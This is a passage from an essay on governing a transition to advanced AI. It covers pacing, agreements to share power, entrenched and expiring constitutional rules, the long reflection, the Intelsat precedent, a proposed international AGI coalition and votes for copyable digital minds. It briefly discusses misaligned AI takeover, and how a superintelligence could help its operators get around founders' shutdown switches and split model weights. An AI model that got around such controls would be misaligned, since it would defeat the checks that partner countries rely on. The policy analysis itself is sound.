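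Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies improve at a pace that does not depend on technology. Suppose the yearly risk is A × x, where A is technology and x falls as the policies improve. If technology grows slowly enough, x falls faster than A rises, and civilisation may survive. If technology speeds up and the policies do not, cumulative risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. They include the case to show the limits of their result, but it closely resembles the pacing problem, because constitutional safeguards depend on bargaining and trust, which take human time.

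Part of the argument does carry over. If AI could help people design, agree on and verify such safeguards as quickly as it helped rulers acquire new powers, a fast transition would leave less time for someone to exploit the gap between the new powers and the safeguards.

### Speed, spread and level

People on both sides of this debate often combine three variables: the speed of growth, its spread (how evenly it reaches different countries, people and fields), and the level of technology that society reaches, however long that takes.

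| Claim | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| A leading country outgrows its rivals | Speed, and uneven spread between countries |
| Courts and voters fall behind | Speed, and uneven spread between technology and institutions |
| Rulers can make their power permanent | Level |
| Turmoil makes people want stability | Speed |
| Small groups can kill millions | Level |
| New wealth unseats old rulers | Spread between people |
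| Rich societies pay for safety | Level of income |
| Rising incomes make people more tolerant | Speed, and even spread between people |
| Stagnation protects rulers | Speed close to zero |

Slowing growth can only postpone the dangers that depend on how advanced technology is rather than how fast it advances. A society that took a century to develop perfect surveillance would still have to decide who controls it, though it would have more time to do so. Treating every premise as a reason to slow down therefore overstates the case for doing so.

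The case for speed has a similar weakness. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns an acceleration that speeds up all technologies together. AI would probably speed up software long before drug trials, and drug trials long before constitutional conventions. It might also deliver new weapons before the defences against them. Uneven acceleration of this kind could make the world more dangerous, even if speeding up everything together would make it safer.

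Whether fast growth threatens incumbents or strengthens them also depends on how widely AI and income gains are spread. If many countries and companies had similar AI, and most people's incomes rose, growth of 30% a year could keep displacing the leaders. Even at 5% a year, a small group that owned nearly all the machines might become impossible to remove, though it would take longer.

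## What to settle in advance and what to leave open

Constitutional safeguards take years to negotiate, and someone who expects superintelligence soon might doubt that people should start now. No constitution will matter if a misaligned AI takes over, and an aligned AI could design a better one than people can. On this view, alignment is the only problem worth working on today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait for AI. They see little sense in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology for editing people's preferences. But they think waiting is a mistake if a problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it, if the chance to act will pass before then, or if the solution takes years to build.

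Superintelligence could arrive too late to prevent a seizure of power. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a government or an AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence developed later, and would be unlikely to use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power alone, because an AI takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

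Some opportunities will also close. AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does the research. Other preparations are slow regardless of technology. A politician elected just before an intelligence explosion might stay in office throughout it and might ignore good advice. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty.

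These are good reasons to start early, but early rules can be bad ones. The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and a mistaken agreement could last as long. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because people who write rules now know less about what they are regulating than later rule-makers will. The safest early agreements therefore postpone decisions that would be hard to reverse. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for the time being, so that people with better advice can decide who gets those systems.

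### Sharing power before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it won this race, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

Suppose two countries are in a race, the winner will control everything, and one country has a 20% chance of winning. Suppose also that the value each country gets is the square root of its share, so each additional slice is worth less than the one before. For the weaker country, a guaranteed 20% share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. It would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4%, because √0.04 is also 0.20. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would accept 64%. Together they need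 only 68% to be as well off as they would be in the race, which leaves another 32% to divide.

The bargain is much less attractive to anyone who values resources linearly, meaning that twice as much is twice as good. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and comfortable probably doesn't think this way, but a movement that wants to spread its religion to as many planets as possible might. Such a movement would value a guaranteed 20% of resources the same as a 20% chance of getting everything, so even a small disadvantage to making the deal would put it off. It would still have a reason to agree if the race were dangerous. If there were a 10% risk that racing led to a war or a loss of control that left everyone with nothing, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to 18%, and the guaranteed 20% would be better.

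Overconfidence can prevent a deal even between cautious rivals. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each of two rivals would accept, depending on how likely it thinks it is to win.

| Each rival's estimate of its own chance | Smallest share each accepts (square root) | Smallest share each accepts (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 60% |
| 70% | 49% | 70% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |

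No deal is possible if each wants more than half. Rivals with square-root values can both be somewhat overconfident and still agree, as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above about 71%. Linear rivals can't agree if both think they are even slightly more likely to win than to lose. Sharing evidence about who is ahead might help them, but it could also reveal that one side is far ahead.

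The winner might also break its promise. If the country with a 20% chance would keep its own word and thinks its rival would do so with probability q, signing is worth 0.45 × (0.2 + 0.8q) to it. That is better than the 0.20 it gets by not signing whenever q is above about 31%, so even an unreliable promise can be worth having. A country with linear values would have to be certain that its rival would comply.

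Finnveden's project list for Forethought includes what he calls "dubiously enforceable promises". For example, the US Congress could pass a law promising not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, whether by force or by superhuman persuasion. He thinks this would be worth doing even if nobody could enforce the law, because it would make later leaders somewhat more likely to comply. That may be so, but a government that intends to break such a promise can make it as easily as an honest one, so rivals can learn little from the promise alone.

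The square-root example also assumes that power can be divided like land. A country with 20% of the world's resources may live well, but if it has only 20% of the votes, a bloc with the other 80% can outvote it every time. A real agreement would have to guarantee specific things, such as territory, a veto over certain decisions or the means of self-defence.

The same opportunity exists within countries. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that agreement to weaken as it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, because those people will work to keep their advantage.

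### Entrenching rules against entrenchment

A power-sharing agreement has to be hard to change, or the winner will change it. MacAskill called this problem the "lock-in paradox" in his 2022 book. People need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, he writes in a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think that liberal democracy may need certain kinds of stability to survive long-term. Hanson's worry that such institutions could themselves cause lock-in applies here too.

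Constitutional lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because many constitutions contain clauses that nobody may amend. The American constitution originally had two. One protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808. The other guarantees every state equal representation in the Senate unless it consents to less, and it has no end date. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and by 2020 California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, but each state still has two senators.

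People can also entrench something terrible. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred any amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Several states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

Unamendable rules protect people only if judges enforce them. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to six that parliament could not alter the constitution's basic structure. Two years later, during Indira Gandhi's emergency, parliament passed an amendment with a clause barring courts from reviewing her election, and the court struck that clause down. Honduras had an unamendable ban on re-electing presidents, but its Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017.

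When a constitution entrenches a bad rule, people have usually been able to replace the whole document or find judges who read it differently. An AI system that enforced a constitution indefinitely, as Forethought describes, could prevent both. It would have stopped Juan Orlando Hernández from running for a second term as president of Honduras, but it would also have enforced the 1861 amendment protecting slavery in the United States, had the states ratified it. People should therefore entrench fewer rules as enforcement becomes more reliable.

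An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the dead have no right to bind the living. Madison replied that a fixed end date would invite factional struggles as it approached, and might leave the country without a government for a time. His objection would be stronger in a period of explosive growth, when even a few months without a government could give someone time to seize power.

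One compromise is to make a few protections for future choice permanent and let nearly all other rules expire unless they are renewed. The permanent rules might require regular elections and forbid anyone from controlling all the armed machines. Rules about taxes, ownership in space or the treatment of digital minds would need renewal. However, even a rule requiring elections has to specify who can vote, which is one of the questions people would want to leave open.

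A reviewer at Crooked Timber complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. The criticism is partly right, since a balance of power among several strong countries could also keep the future open without permanent written rules, but only if none of them outgrew the rest.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed postponing the largest decisions for much longer. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level. It would then enter a "long reflection", a long period spent working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short time compared with the billions of years civilisation might last. He points out that even Aristotle, who thought hard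 about ethics, defended slavery, and that people today probably make equally serious mistakes.

Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that to reach this safe period, humanity would first have to make the decisions that the period is meant for examining. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* reports a related criticism, that reducing risk and keeping options open can conflict, so it may make no sense to treat them as separate stages.

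Stocker also doubts that the arrangement could last. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most of them would make sacrifices for people they would never meet. Anyone who expected someone else to break the agreement and claim the galaxy would have a reason to break it first. Preventing this might require an authoritarian government. Stocker considers whether powerful computers could shorten the reflection to a few days, but argues that people could still make disastrous choices while building them.

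More thought might not improve people's values. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether today's values might be a lucky accident that a thousand years of further change would undo. MacAskill answered that good arguments influence what people believe, but only weakly, and that the reflection is meant to give those arguments more influence. That is a reason to protect free debate, but it doesn't show that debate will bring agreement. Stocker doubts that it will, because some good ways of life are incompatible.

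MacAskill now presents a less demanding goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a society on course for an excellent future without having chosen one. It would have little risk of catastrophe, many options open and enough stability that nobody could easily overturn these conditions. The long reflection is one possible version of such a society. The broader goal avoids the objection to a 10,000-year halt, but it doesn't resolve the lock-in paradox because it still requires both openness and stability.

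Society might approach that goal in short steps. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that the leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month. Its leaders would then know more and could decide whether to extend the pause. A world convention could likewise spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year, then negotiate a longer-lasting one.

Jacob Watts, a commenter on the essay, points out that gradual lock-in could also take the form of a series of ever-longer constitutions. Whether it does depends on who decides on each renewal. If the people in power can renew the constitution themselves, temporary rule becomes permanent, as MacAskill warns. Renewal is more likely to reflect a real wish for more time if it also needs the consent of people who have lost out under the current constitution. Another commenter, OscarD, worries that opponents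 will resist even a one-month pause if they are told it may become a long one.

A freeze on one irreversible step, such as claiming other solar systems, looks more practical than a pause on everything. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries set aside their territorial claims without giving them up, and the continent has stayed peaceful since. But Antarctica has offered little worth fighting over, and other solar systems might offer a great deal.

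### Intelsat's temporary terms

Countries have shared control of a powerful new technology under temporary rules before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim terms in 1964, only two years after Congress authorised the project. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

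The United States' allies still had some influence. Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, and Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. In return for such favourable terms, the United States had to agree to negotiate permanent ones later. Those talks began in 1969. The new terms capped the American vote at 40% and took effect in February 1973, about three years later than the interim agreement had aimed for.

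The Americans gave up that much power because both sides expected the US technological lead to shrink. The United States cared most about early decisions, such as what kind of satellite to build, and was willing to accept less influence later. AGI could instead widen the leader's advantage during the interim period, which would give it less reason to renegotiate at the end. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then refuse the same bargain.

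### A temporary coalition to build AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's design. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree in order to pass one.

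The proposal includes some physical protection against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, all the founders would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model. This is better than a promise, but the protection might weaken with time, because a superintelligent AI could help its operators build new data centres or train another model without the parts held by the other founders.

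The founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. China could join later but would not be a founder. Neither would Taiwan, despite its chip factories, because leaving it out might make China more willing to take part. The United States similarly kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first talks on Intelsat, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

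Forethought defends a coalition of democracies by arguing that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. The first argument is reasonable as a claim about how many moral views the project would represent, but seven billion people would still have no say over a project that might come to govern them. Forethought calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

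The interim terms would end five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But the draft treaty has no rule for what happens if members can't agree on new terms by then. Amending it would require American consent, so the United States could keep its majority by stalling. A better default would reduce the dominant member's votes each year after the deadline, which would give it a reason to negotiate. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of this work as unfinished research that it doesn't plan to continue.

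Temporary arrangements often outlast their deadlines. The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave five countries permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council, and provided for members to consider, after ten years, whether to hold a conference to review it. In 1955 they agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but they never have. Any of the five can block an amendment. West Germany's constitution of 1949 was also provisional, and was expected to last until a reunited country wrote another. Germany reunited in 1990 and kept the old one, which had worked well. Two cases can't establish how often temporary arrangements end on time, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether those who benefit from the interim terms can block their replacement.

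### A convention of a thousand people

Finnveden's constitutional convention of about 1,000 people would represent the world much better, because countries would send delegates in proportion to their populations. The delegates would use approval voting, in which each person can support as many options as they like and the one with the most support wins. This favours proposals that many people can accept over those that a minority strongly prefers.

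India and China would each have about 175 delegates, and the United States about 42. Many small countries would have one or none. If governments chose the delegates, China's might vote as a bloc. Randomly selected citizens would be harder to control, though a government could still pressure those it could reach. Either way, the United States, the country most likely to lead in AI, would have about 4% of the votes and little reason to obey a decision it disliked. The 52% in Forethought's proposal might persuade the United States to join, but it offers everyone else much less.

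Timing is another difficulty. Finnveden suggests a first round of one year, while a plan in Forethought's series has the United States pause frontier development for only a month while countries draft treaties. Chinese models have lately been about seven months behind, so the United States could stop for a month and stay ahead, but not for a year unless China stopped too. But a month is very little time for a thousand strangers to decide who owns space and what rights digital minds have. They could agree on much more if governments prepared drafts beforehand.

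### Votes for minds that can be copied

Dividing votes by population is fair only while nobody can increase the population at will. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems could be conscious. If some are, they may deserve to be represented, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that one vote each would give most power to the minds that copied themselves fastest.

Suppose a country has 300 million human voters and gives votes to one million digital minds, whose number then doubles every month. After nine months there would be 512 million digital minds, a majority of voters, and after a year they would have 93% of the votes. Their makers might gain even more than the minds would, because a company that could choose what its AI systems want could in effect create voters for its favourite party.

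Forethought would avoid this problem in an international project by fixing each country's share of the votes. It adds that countries could also grow quickly without digital citizens, by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. But fixed shares become less fair as populations grow at different rates. Suppose two countries each have 100 million citizens and half the votes, and one grows to 900 million. Each of its citizens then has a ninth of the influence of a citizen in the other country. If votes followed population instead, the growing country would have 90% of them and could rule the other. Britain's parliament had a similar problem with fixed shares. Before 1832, Old Sarum, which had almost no inhabitants, elected two members, while the fast-growing industrial town of Manchester had none of its own.

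A mind and all its copies could share a single vote, so that copying brought no political gain. This would work well at first, when the copies were nearly identical. After twenty years of separate lives, they might disagree about a lot and reasonably object to sharing a vote. Companies could also get around the rule by making slightly different minds and claiming that none was a copy.

Another option is to limit how fast the electorate can grow. If new digital voters could add no more than 1% to the total number of votes each year, and the number of human voters stayed the same, people would keep their majority for about seventy years. That would give them time to learn whether these minds had interests of their own and who controlled them. But in the meantime, billions of minds that might be conscious could have almost no say in how people treated them.

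Giving digital minds the vote would be difficult to reverse, since they could soon outvote anyone who wanted to take it away. That is a good reason to limit how many votes they get at first. But if existing voters alone decided when to raise the limit, they might never do so, especially if they lived off the work of minds that couldn't vote. A law could instead raise the limit on a fixed schedule unless an independent body found evidence that the minds were not conscious or that their makers controlled their votes.
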